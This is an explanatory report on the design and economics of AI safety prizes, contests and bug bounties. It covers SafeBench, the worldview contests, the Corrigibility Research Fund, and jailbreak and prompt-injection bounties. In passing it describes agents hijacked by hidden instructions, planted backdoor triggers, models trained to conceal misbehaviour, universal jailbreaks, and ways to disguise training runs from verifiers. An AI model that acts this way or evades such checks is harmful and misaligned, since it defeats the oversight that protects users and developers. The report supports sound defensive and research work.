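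Attracting entrants is harder than excluding them. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, and its organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time. The Center for AI Safety's early contests drew more interest when the topic was close to mainstream machine learning, which suggests that organisers should wait until a well-cited paper has defined a problem before running a contest on it. Critics of AI Alignment Awards also objected to its judging, complaining that students would do the first round and that large prizes awarded by an unsuitable panel would look suspicious to established researchers.

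ARC built trust easily by announcing some awards early. It evaluated the 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted by mid-January, and announced $70,000 in awards before the final deadline in mid-February. Later entrants could see what kind of proposal won and that ARC was in fact awarding money.

### Contests to change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments about how soon very capable AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead said that entries would win by changing his own probability estimates. He estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, if AI that could do any human job arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this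 estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would earn $500,000, and bigger shifts would earn more. He also estimated a 20 percent chance that such AI would arrive by 2043, and moving that estimate to 10 or 45 percent would earn the same prize.

Entrants couldn't check whether Beckstead had changed his mind, however exact these numbers look, and a funder that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a problem may not want to learn that it was mistaken. The Future Fund therefore asked a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to read some of the most popular entries and pick out any that deserved a prize but hadn't received one. This is a good safeguard against biased judges, and fairly cheap because the panel doesn't have to read everything. However, its members had proved themselves only on forecasts over much shorter periods.

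Readers found gaps in the conditions for winning. One pointed out that an entrant would have won nothing for showing that some other problem deserved the money more, even though that argument could have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars. Another feared that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't rely on, and that the fund would then take the lack of winners as evidence that it was right. A sponsor that wants to be proved wrong therefore has to explain in detail why it believes what it does.

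Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023. Its rules offered six essay prizes totaling $225,000, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. They stayed anonymous so that nobody could write for one person's opinions, but the rules disclosed that their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control ranged from about 5 percent to about 50 percent.

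The contest drew 135 essays. If each ran to the suggested maximum of 5,000 words, one person would need about 45 hours to read them all once. Open Philanthropy used an initial panel to remove entries that weren't made in good faith, then chose at least 24 finalists and picked the winners from those.

Schukraft (2023) concedes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Most of the winners argued that AI was less dangerous, or further off, than many people at Open Philanthropy believed. The announcement didn't give the judges' estimates after reading the winning entries. One commenter complained that almost nobody would be able to use the results without knowing which arguments had impressed the judges.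 Writing a paragraph on each winner, with the judges' estimates before and after, would have taken little time compared with the judging.

The judges' favourite challenge to their views came from outside the contest. Open Philanthropy retroactively awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any prize in the contest, for a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another.

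### Holding the money safely

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about seven weeks after the Future Fund announced its contest. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy accepted essays published since the original announcement into its own contest, but its total prize money was less than half of one of the Future Fund's $500,000 awards.

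Entrants work before they are paid, so they bear the risk that the sponsor won't be able to pay. A 10 percent chance of this would deter the able team in the earlier examples as much as a 10 percent chance that the judges are unfair. A sponsor can remove most of this risk by giving the full prize money in cash to an independent organisation before the contest opens, with written instructions to pay whoever the judges choose. A separate bank account in the sponsor's own name isn't enough, because creditors can usually claim the money in it. Even a gift can be at risk if the donor becomes insolvent soon afterwards. FTX's administrators, for example, asked recipients to return some of the money it had given them.

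A sponsor can deposit the prize money in advance only if it knows the most it could owe. That would have been hard for the Future Fund, which promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved its probabilities far enough and didn't cap the total. The argument that donors should let their money grow before paying it out applies less to prize money they have already promised. If a donor keeps that money in the shares of AI companies, the entrants bear part of the risk.

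### SafeBench

SafeBench was a competition for new benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI, run by the Center for AI Safety and funded by Schmidt Sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it drew nearly 100 entries in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Many contest organizers overlook the second criterion, which matters because a benchmark can be accurate and still measure something nobody needs to improve.

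In 2025 the judges divided $250,000 among eight winners. Three received $50,000:

- Cybench consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
- AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. It has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests.
- BackdoorLLM compares ways of planting hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave.

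The other five received $20,000 each. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications, and JailBreakV tests attacks on models that read images. The Situational Awareness Dataset uses more than 13,000 questions to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. BioLP-bench tests whether models can find mistakes in biology lab protocols. Poser contains 324 pairs of models, one well-behaved and the other trained to hide its misbehaviour, which researchers must tell apart using only the models' internal workings.

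Some of this work had users before it won, so the prize didn't cause them to adopt it. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench, and the American institute had adapted AgentDojo for its own tests. Cybench also became outdated quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve essentially all of its tasks when given repeated attempts. A funder who wants a benchmark to stay useful might hold back some of the prize for a harder version a year later.

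Most of the winning benchmarks had appeared as papers in 2024, and academics publish benchmarks without prizes. The average payment per entry makes it even less likely that the money paid for the work:

| Contest | Entries | Largest award offered | Largest award made | Total awarded | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Nearly 100 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | About $600 |
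| Future Fund | Unknown | $1.5 million | None | None | None |
| Open Philanthropy | 135 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 | $1,700 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |

An average of $1,400 can be enough to persuade someone to think about a problem for a few days. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK, including time spent understanding the problem. But $2,500 wouldn't cover even a month of a researcher's time, and a benchmark such as Cybench takes a team much longer than that. SafeBench may have persuaded some academics to choose a safety topic or tidy up their code for release, but it can't have financed many benchmarks.

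### A prize for solving alignment

If small prizes achieve little, a funder might consider a very large one. In 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours examining a heavily advertised prize for solving hard problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Such a prize might cost between $10 million and $2 billion in total.

The study used the Millennium Prizes as a benchmark. These have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems since 2000, and the study relied on a rough guess that they had attracted 7 million hours of work. If an alignment prize attracted one-fortieth as much, it would add 175,000 hours, or about 5 percent, to all the time people had ever spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then work out to about $5,700 per hour of work.

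That figure is too pessimistic in one way, because a sponsor pays only if somebody wins. With a 5 percent chance of a winner, the expected cost is $50 million, or about $290 an hour. But the same calculation gives only $1 per hour of work for the Millennium Prizes, so mathematicians weren't working for the money, and a prize a thousand times bigger wouldn't attract a thousand times the effort. According to the study, $100 million would probably attract about as many good entries as $1 billion.

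The bigger obstacle is to say what would count as winning. A mathematician can hand over a proof for others to check. Nobody can hand over a demonstration that a future AI system, perhaps more capable than any of the judges, will stay safe. Each of the obvious substitutes has a serious flaw:

- *A verdict by experts.* If the rule is that five alignment researchers must think a method will work, entrants can't tell in advance what would persuade them, and researchers who disagree with those five won't respect the result.
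- *A technical milestone.* One suggestion was to reverse engineer every part of a neural network as large as GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The sponsor would have to define a complete explanation, perhaps as one that lets people predict the network's answers to strange new images. It might then owe a fortune for explaining a kind of network that hardly anyone still uses.
- *Planted flaws.* A sponsor could train 100 models, give half of them a hidden harmful goal, and pay for a method that identifies which. Success is easy to check here, but a method that finds goals planted by people may miss those that arise by themselves in training.

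A prize for planted flaws is still worth considering, as long as nobody describes it as a prize for solving alignment. Rethink Priorities also leaned toward splitting the problem, and quoted a colleague who would prefer several $10 million contests to one of $100 million, because mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning engineers are interested in different questions.

The study proposed three checks on a prize question before launch: nearly all alignment researchers accept it, the people it should attract like it, and a determined sceptic has tried to find flaws in it. The first is probably too strict for a field with so much disagreement. The sceptic's review is worth having for any large prize, since a bad question could waste hundreds of people's time or teach them to make AI more powerful instead of safer.

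### Prizes for verifying agreements about AI

A win condition is easier to state for technology that verifies agreements about AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that government and industry form a consortium to develop this technology. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. The consortium would run two types of contest, funded mostly by philanthropists. A 2010 law already lets US agencies hold prize competitions, fund the prizes with private money and have a nonprofit run the competitions, as long as donors get no special treatment.

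In the simpler contests, the organisers would specify a problem and pay whoever solved it, without giving entrants hardware or money in advance. IFP suggests two targets.

The first is to work out what a data centre is doing from measurements such as its power use and temperature. Training a large model tends to produce big, synchronised peaks in power, while running a finished model usually draws less power, and more evenly. Telling training from running may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything, so IFP wants the prizes to go to methods that resist tampering. The prizes could pay some teams to disguise training runs and others to detect them, with a limit on how much computing power a disguise may waste. A detector would still be very useful if cheats could evade it only by wasting half their chips.

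The second target is a *zero-knowledge proof* that takes less computation. This cryptographic method could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else about the model, but existing proofs are far too slow for the largest models. IFP can point to the industry-funded ZPrize contests as a precedent. They gave out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, and all the entries are open source. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category saw a gain of up to 150 times. Even a tenfold gain is no use if the method started out a million times too slow, so a prize for AI should specify the most computation a proof may use instead of rewarding any improvement.

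IFP also proposes a grand challenge in which teams try to cheat one another. It would work like this:

1. Companies and governments describe agreements they might one day want to verify.
2. Teams, which could include companies and national AI institutes, propose verification systems. Experts look for weaknesses on paper and select the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a development budget and its own small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, on which it runs real AI work.
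4. The teams sign mock agreements, for example to run models but not train them.
5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that prove another team broke one.

Only a few teams could take part because the hardware is so expensive. A single rack of the latest chips can cost more than $3 million, so racks for five teams would cost at least $15 million unless companies donated them. The reason to spend so much is that a verification system has to withstand people who are trying hard to beat it, and a fixed set of test cases can't adapt the way people do.

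Two teams competing for the prizes could agree that one will cheat and leave evidence for the other to find, then share the reward. To prevent this, a team that is caught should lose at least as much as its accuser wins. The organisers should also secretly order some teams to obey the agreement. Otherwise every team has a reason to cheat, and the organisers can't measure how often a system accuses innocent teams. In a real agreement, false accusations could be as damaging as missed violations.

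IFP concedes that no mock contest can match the attacks a powerful state's intelligence services would make on a real agreement. Contestants also won't blackmail an employee or tamper with chips at the factory, but the experts who review the designs on paper can at least consider those attacks.

### Rewarding work that already exists

A sponsor who can't say in advance what would win a prize can wait to see what people produce and then reward the best work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute manages as a volunteer, began doing this in 2026. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, interrupt it or shut it down. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund would spend at least $200,000 during the year, about half on grants and half on retroactive prizes. It planned to award $40,000 at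 the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December.

Harms looks for good work on forums and preprint sites instead of taking applications for the prizes, and anyone can send him suggestions. Research on corrigibility ranges from pure theory to experiments such as *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives AI agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with staying under human control.

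Harms relies heavily on prizes because finished work is easier to judge than a plan, many people may try for each prize, and nobody has to write an application. The fund's grants show why avoiding applications matters. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that more than 100 people applied for a total of about $2.5 million. Harms read every application but could award only $132,000, to eight applicants. Many of the grantees, however, were newcomers who needed the money to start, so a prize would have come too late. The fund hopes to use grants to start projects and prizes to top up the successful ones.

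Because one person chooses the winners, the conflict-of-interest rules are strict. Harms can't give awards to himself, his family or anyone at his institute. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that holds the money, has the final say on every award.

The first retroactive awards can't prompt much additional work, because the fund opened in the middle of 2026 and rewards work from the whole year, including some finished before anyone knew about the money. The financial incentive to work toward later awards is also weak. Suppose a project costs $10,000 of a researcher's time, the chance that the fund still has money next year is 70 percent, and the chance of winning is 20 percent if it does. The prize would have to exceed $71,000 to justify the work financially, which is most of what the fund planned to spend on prizes in its first year. The fund's awards therefore mostly encourage people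 who already want to do the work, though public recognition may add to the effect. Harms tries to improve the odds by letting the same work win again in later years.

### Selling shares in a future prize

A researcher who needs money before a prize is awarded can sell investors *impact certificates*, which are shares in whatever the project later earns from prizes or retroactive funders. The investors then take on some of the risk that the project earns little or nothing.

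Manifund, a charitable funding platform, tried letting entrants in Open Philanthropy's essay contest sell shares of their potential winnings. In its example, Alice values her potential winnings at $5,000 and sells Bob a 20 percent share for $1,000. She wins a third prize of $25,000, pays Bob $5,000 and keeps $20,000. She would have kept his $1,000 even if she had won nothing. If she had a 5 percent chance at each of the three sizes of prize, her expected winnings would be $5,625, so her $5,000 valuation was fair and left Bob a small expected profit.

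Manifund also offered $50 for 5 percent of any essay written in good faith, which valued each essay at $1,000. If it had bought 5 percent of all 135 essays, it would have paid $6,750 for a 5 percent share of $225,000, or $11,250. But an author who knows she has written something excellent will refuse, and an investor who ends up with only the weaker essays could lose everything. Investors therefore have to read the work and judge it. This is the main attraction for a retroactive funder, because people risking their own money do some of the searching and selecting that grantmakers would otherwise do.

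It did less for people who couldn't afford to start writing. Authors could describe an essay they hadn't written and see what investors would bid, but Manifund asked them not to accept a bid until they were confident they would submit the essay. Buyers also had to be accredited investors, who meet legal tests of wealth or expertise.

Critics have objected since 2022 that investors in such certificates would gain from a project's success without paying for the harm if it fails. Suppose a project to publish a new way of training models costs $200,000. It has an even chance of making AI safer, which would be worth $10 million, or of teaching models to evade monitoring, which would do $20 million of damage. On average it does $5 million of harm, so a sensible grantmaker would refuse to fund it. But if a retroactive funder pays $1 million for successes and nothing for failures, investors expect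 to receive $500,000 for their $200,000. Ordinary prizes have the same flaw, but certificates make it worse by bringing in outside money to fund such gambles.

Several remedies could help:

- The funder can pay no more than a project seemed to be worth when it started, counting the risks that a careful person would have seen. The project above would earn nothing even if it turned out well. But judges would have to ignore what they now know, and investors would have to trust them to do so.
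- Investors can put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. In the example, any deposit above $600,000 would make the project a bad investment. It would also exclude most small investors, and harm from a published idea is often impossible to trace.
- Someone can screen projects for danger before anyone may sell shares in them. This brings back some of a grantmaker's work, though it is quicker to ask whether a project could do serious harm than whether it is the best use of the money.

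Letting people bet against bad projects wouldn't be enough. Such bets can lower a certificate's price only to zero, so a harmful project looks no worse to investors than a useless one.

An essay contest is a fairly safe place to try certificates, because a bad essay seldom does much damage. The risk of funding harmful work is harder to manage for the Corrigibility Research Fund, which is meant to get researchers to team up with investors in a similar way. One reader of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good, because a few executives could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power. If that is right, screening by people who favour corrigibility won't catch the danger, and the fund will pay for harm each time a project succeeds. When Harms announced the fund, he acknowledged the risk of misuse but thought that known methods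 such as democratic oversight could help, and he encouraged work on corrigibility's downsides.

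## Running bounties for flaws in AI systems

A bounty program stays open and pays for each valid report, unlike a prize contest, which closes once the judges pick the winners. Bounties therefore suit work that many people can do in small pieces, such as finding flaws in a product that the public uses. Software companies have long paid bounties for security bugs, and AI companies now also pay for some flaws in how their models behave.

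### From scope to disclosure

Anthropic runs its public security bounty through HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies. The process is fairly typical:

1. *Scope.* The company lists the systems that people may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Anthropic excludes attacks that overload its servers or trick its employees, and anything to do with what its models say.
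2. *Price list.* More serious flaws earn more. A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation may earn $100.
3. *Report.* The researcher, often called a hunter, sends steps for reproducing the flaw and a working demonstration.
4. *Triage.* Staff try to reproduce the flaw, and sort the reports into valid, duplicate and worthless ones. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days.
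5. *Payment.* Only the first reproducible report of a flaw earns anything, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty.
6. *Repair and disclosure.* The company fixes the flaw, and the hunter can publish it once Anthropic has agreed to the timing in writing.

Without the payment rules, a hunter could split one mistake into ten reports, or get ten friends to send in the same one.

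### Why a safety flaw is harder to define

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded problems with its models' behaviour. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company excluded them because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a similar difficulty. A security hole needs closing, but the risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature that the company wants to protect.

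Part of the problem is that a model may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next, whereas a software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps. OpenAI (2026) runs a safety bounty that pays for prompt injections, in which an attacker's text hijacks somebody else's AI agent, only if they work at least half the time. Suppose a reviewer tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. The reviewer would have a 38 percent chance of rejecting an attack that really works half the time, and a 15 percent chance of accepting one that works only 30 percent of the time.

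The 50 percent threshold may also be too high. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 critique of the companies' schemes, argues that it should be far lower because one success can do great damage. The objection is strongest when attackers can easily make many attempts. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 1 percent of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them. But a reviewer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an attack work at least once. A funder could accept low success rates provided the hunter supplies complete logs, including the failures.

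Severity is hard to agree on too. After re-releasing its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks and runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to turn the draft into an industry standard.

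A jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A price list based on the scale should therefore specify the date on which severity is judged. It should also leave out how easy the jailbreak is to find, because a hunter could raise that part of the score by leaking the method.

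Finally, fixing a flaw may also do harm. Developers commonly use classifiers, separate AI systems that block suspicious requests, and a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers stricter than earlier models' and accepts that they stop some legitimate work. A company might reasonably decide that a minor jailbreak isn't worth fixing, but the person who found it would still want to be paid.

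OpenAI deals with this by limiting which reports it pays for. Outside its listed categories, it considers only flaws with a direct path to harm and specific steps for fixing them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it can't reward requests for general product improvements. These limits keep the programme manageable, but they tend to exclude flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix, which may be the most important ones to learn about.

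Single examples may also be worth very little. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models. A researcher told Rethink Priorities, for its 2023 study of safety bounties, that OpenAI had learned nothing valuable from the entries. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design, and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of one underlying problem. A large collection of reports can still show which kinds of attack are common, even if each one is unremarkable.

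### What the companies offered in late 2026

OpenAI's security bounty, which covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, pays the most. It had rewarded 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its typical payments for all but minor flaws more than fourfold, as Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000. Bonuses multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and the advertised maximum implies another 1.15 for the most loyal hunters:

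$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

In an example from OpenAI, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577 instead of $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI also offered to pay the difference to hunters it had paid in the previous 30 days. Any funder that plans to raise its bounties should consider a similar offer, because hunters who expect a rise will otherwise delay reporting flaws.

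The safety bounty, which OpenAI opened to the public in March 2026, pays much less. It covers hijacked agents, agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around its account controls. Quinn gives the top payment as $7,500. When the critique of the companies' schemes appeared, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

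OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty but has a separate programme for those that could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions. A team that needed several methods could win $10,000 (OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025)). A version for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 had five questions and the same top reward. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants must describe their experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

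Anthropic has a similar programme, and its top payment has risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted hunters receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the latest safeguards. The company pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. Free access matters because testing can be expensive, and it authorises hunters to send requests that would otherwise look like an attack. Since mid-2026, researchers have also been able to report jailbreaks for cyberattacks to Anthropic through HackerOne.

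Google set up its AI bounty in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data through its most important products, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data (SecurityWeek). Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000, according to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. One panel considers each report under both Google's security rules and its abuse rules and awards the higher payment, so hunters don't lose money by choosing the wrong category.

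Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs contests on a public platform called the Arena. In October 2026 it launched its largest, with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through hidden instructions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest and that new scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November. A contest like this limits what the sponsors can owe, unlike an open bounty. Tests run in simulated environments, and a person must direct any AI agent that a contestant uses. Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

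| Programme | What it rewards | Most it pays | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software vulnerabilities | About $172,000, with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 | The public |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Vetted applicants |
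| Google AI bounty | Attacks on users through AI products | $30,000, with bonuses | The public |
| Gray Swan contest | Hijacked agents | $300,000 in total | The public |

### What a higher price buys

Rethink Priorities estimates that software bounties attract about one participant per $50 of prize money. Companies that offer more also tend to be better known, so adding $50 wouldn't necessarily bring another participant. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to try to isolate the effect of bounty size, and estimated that a 10 percent rise in bounties brings in only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. If that held for larger changes, doubling a bounty would increase reports by 7 to 15 percent, and OpenAI's fourfold rise would increase them by 15 to 32 percent.

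Many hunters evidently work for reputation, practice or fun as well as money, though 22 people had each earned more than $1 million on HackerOne by 2022. Larger bounties may also improve the reports without adding many, since they give experts a reason to spend a month on a difficult flaw instead of a day on an easy one.

More hunters also mean more duplicate reports. Suppose each hunter has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that carries a single $10,000 bounty. With five hunters, the chance that somebody finds it is 41 percent, and each can expect to earn $819 on average. With fifty, somebody almost certainly finds it, but the company receives about five reports of the same flaw and each hunter's expected earnings fall to $199. If the flaw is obscure and each hunter has only a 0.5 percent chance of finding it, increasing the number of hunters from 50 to 500 raises the chance of discovery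 from 22 to 92 percent. Large crowds are therefore most useful for flaws that are hard to find, though casual participants are least able to find them.

Gray Swan has seen this with AI. In its first contest, in 2024, a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models led the field, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Companies have since made their models much more robust, and attacking agents takes more technical skill. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The company has responded with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Higher bounties alone wouldn't create those skills quickly.

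Top payments look low for the rarest and most dangerous flaws. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing, some of it through a bounty, hadn't produced a universal jailbreak (Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026)). If an expert who values her time at $100 an hour expects to need 1,000 hours, the attempt costs her $100,000. That is twice OpenAI's reward and nearly three times Anthropic's, so she would lose money even if she were sure to succeed. A funder could offer far more, or pay some of the cost in advance, as with the able team in the earlier examples. Rethink Priorities suggests letting hunters propose a line of attack, with organisers committing to a reward for particular findings before the work starts.

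An unclaimed bounty is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If testers found a universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average, they would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. A thousand attackers could do the same amount of testing in an hour each. Companies that cite a bounty as evidence that a safeguard works should therefore report how many skilled people tried to break it and for how long.

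### When machines write the reports

Suppose it costs $200 of staff time to check a report. If 15 percent of reports are valid, the company spends about $1,330 on triage for each valid one. If the valid share falls to 3 percent, it spends about $6,670. The share could fall this far even if the number of valid reports stayed the same. A programme that once received 100 reports, 15 of them valid, might now receive 500, still with 15 valid, and its triage bill would rise from $20,000 to $100,000.

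False reports became a real problem for bug bounties in 2025 and 2026, because language models let anyone generate a plausible report of a flaw that didn't exist. Ars Technica's *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that the flood of submissions forced some companies to suspend their programmes. In January 2026 curl, a free tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties. Jackson's *Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking* adds that Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, also ended its bounty, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a major programme for open-source software, paused submissions.

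A project that stops paying for reports can still accept them. If bounty hunters respond as weakly to price as Sridhar and Ng found, it may lose few good reports, while people who send in junk for money lose interest. But their estimate comes from programmes that pay, and may not hold when the price drops to zero. A volunteer project also has the goodwill of its users, which a rich AI company can't count on.

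Companies that still pay bounties have tried to make hunters do more of the checking. Anthropic doesn't ban AI tools, but hunters must confirm each flaw and supply a working demonstration. The company may close false AI-written reports without further discussion. OpenAI pays a 15 percent bonus for reproducible demonstrations, though it doesn't describe the bonus as a response to AI-written reports. The bonus probably improves good reports more than it discourages bad ones, since people with nothing to report wouldn't have won it anyway.

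A deposit would discourage bad reports directly. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, writes that his company has spent a lot of engineers' time on worthless reports, including some that the bounty platforms lacked the expertise to filter out. Suppose a bounty pays *B* and the hunter loses a deposit *D* if the report turns out to be invalid. If the report has a chance *v* of being valid and costs almost nothing to write, sending it is worthwhile only when

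*v* × *B* > (1 − *v*) × *D*

With a $1,000 bounty, a $31 deposit is enough to make submitting a report with a 3 percent chance of success lose money on average. A careful researcher with a 60 percent chance would still expect to gain about $588. For a $50,000 bounty, though, the deposit would have to be more than $1,500, which many students couldn't risk. A company that keeps forfeited deposits also gains by rejecting valid reports, so it would be better to give the money to a charity.

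Another remedy is to have an AI model screen the reports first. Suppose a filter costs $2 a report and passes 95 percent of valid reports and 10 percent of the others. In the example with 500 reports, staff would check only about 63, and the cost per valid report would drop to about $950, less than before the flood of reports. But the filter would reject one valid report in twenty before anyone saw it. For jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, it would be safer to let hunters appeal a rejection by paying a small deposit.

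AI also finds many real flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for securing critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. At that rate, fixing flaws may become a tighter bottleneck than finding them, and paying people to fix them may do more good than raising bounties. A company can also run the models on its own systems first and reserve its bounty for the flaws they miss. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes.

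However, outside bug hunters don't always get the best tools. Anthropic's classifiers aim to block bug-bounty work done with Fable 5 because it closely resembles real hacking. Since October 2026, researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities have been able to apply for a version with fewer safeguards. The restriction favours established researchers, since newcomers have no such record.

### Who gets to know

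OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to keep every prompt, answer, finding and message secret. Anthropic forbids participants in its model safety bounty to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. In its security bounty, however, Anthropic supports publication once the timing is agreed, and promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

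The companies have good reason to keep biology reports secret, since a report may contain both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers it produced. But the same jailbreak may work on another company's model, and secrecy prevents that company from learning about it. Rethink Priorities also worries that a bounty could pay people to keep quiet about findings they would otherwise have published. A philanthropist who adds money to a secret bounty is therefore mostly helping one company. Contributing would make sense only if the company agrees to warn other developers.

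A company could also keep methods secret while publishing how many reports it received, how many it accepted, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI could tell why its safety bounty had rewarded only six reports. According to the critique of the programme, the most likely explanation is that the systems were robust, but it is also possible that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI was trying to save money.

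Anthropic discloses flaws it finds in other people's software in stages. It first publishes a hash of the report, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but can later prove that the report existed at the time. It adds the flaw's status and severity after telling the software's maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Bounty programmes could do the same for jailbreaks, while keeping dangerous details out of the final version. Bounty hunters would then have evidence of who reported a flaw first, and outsiders could see whether old reports were still waiting for a fix.

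*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre that would pass reports on to every developer they might affect. The centre would need good security, since it would hold working attacks on many companies' models. It would also need to share the most dangerous reports only with developers that could use them to fix flaws.

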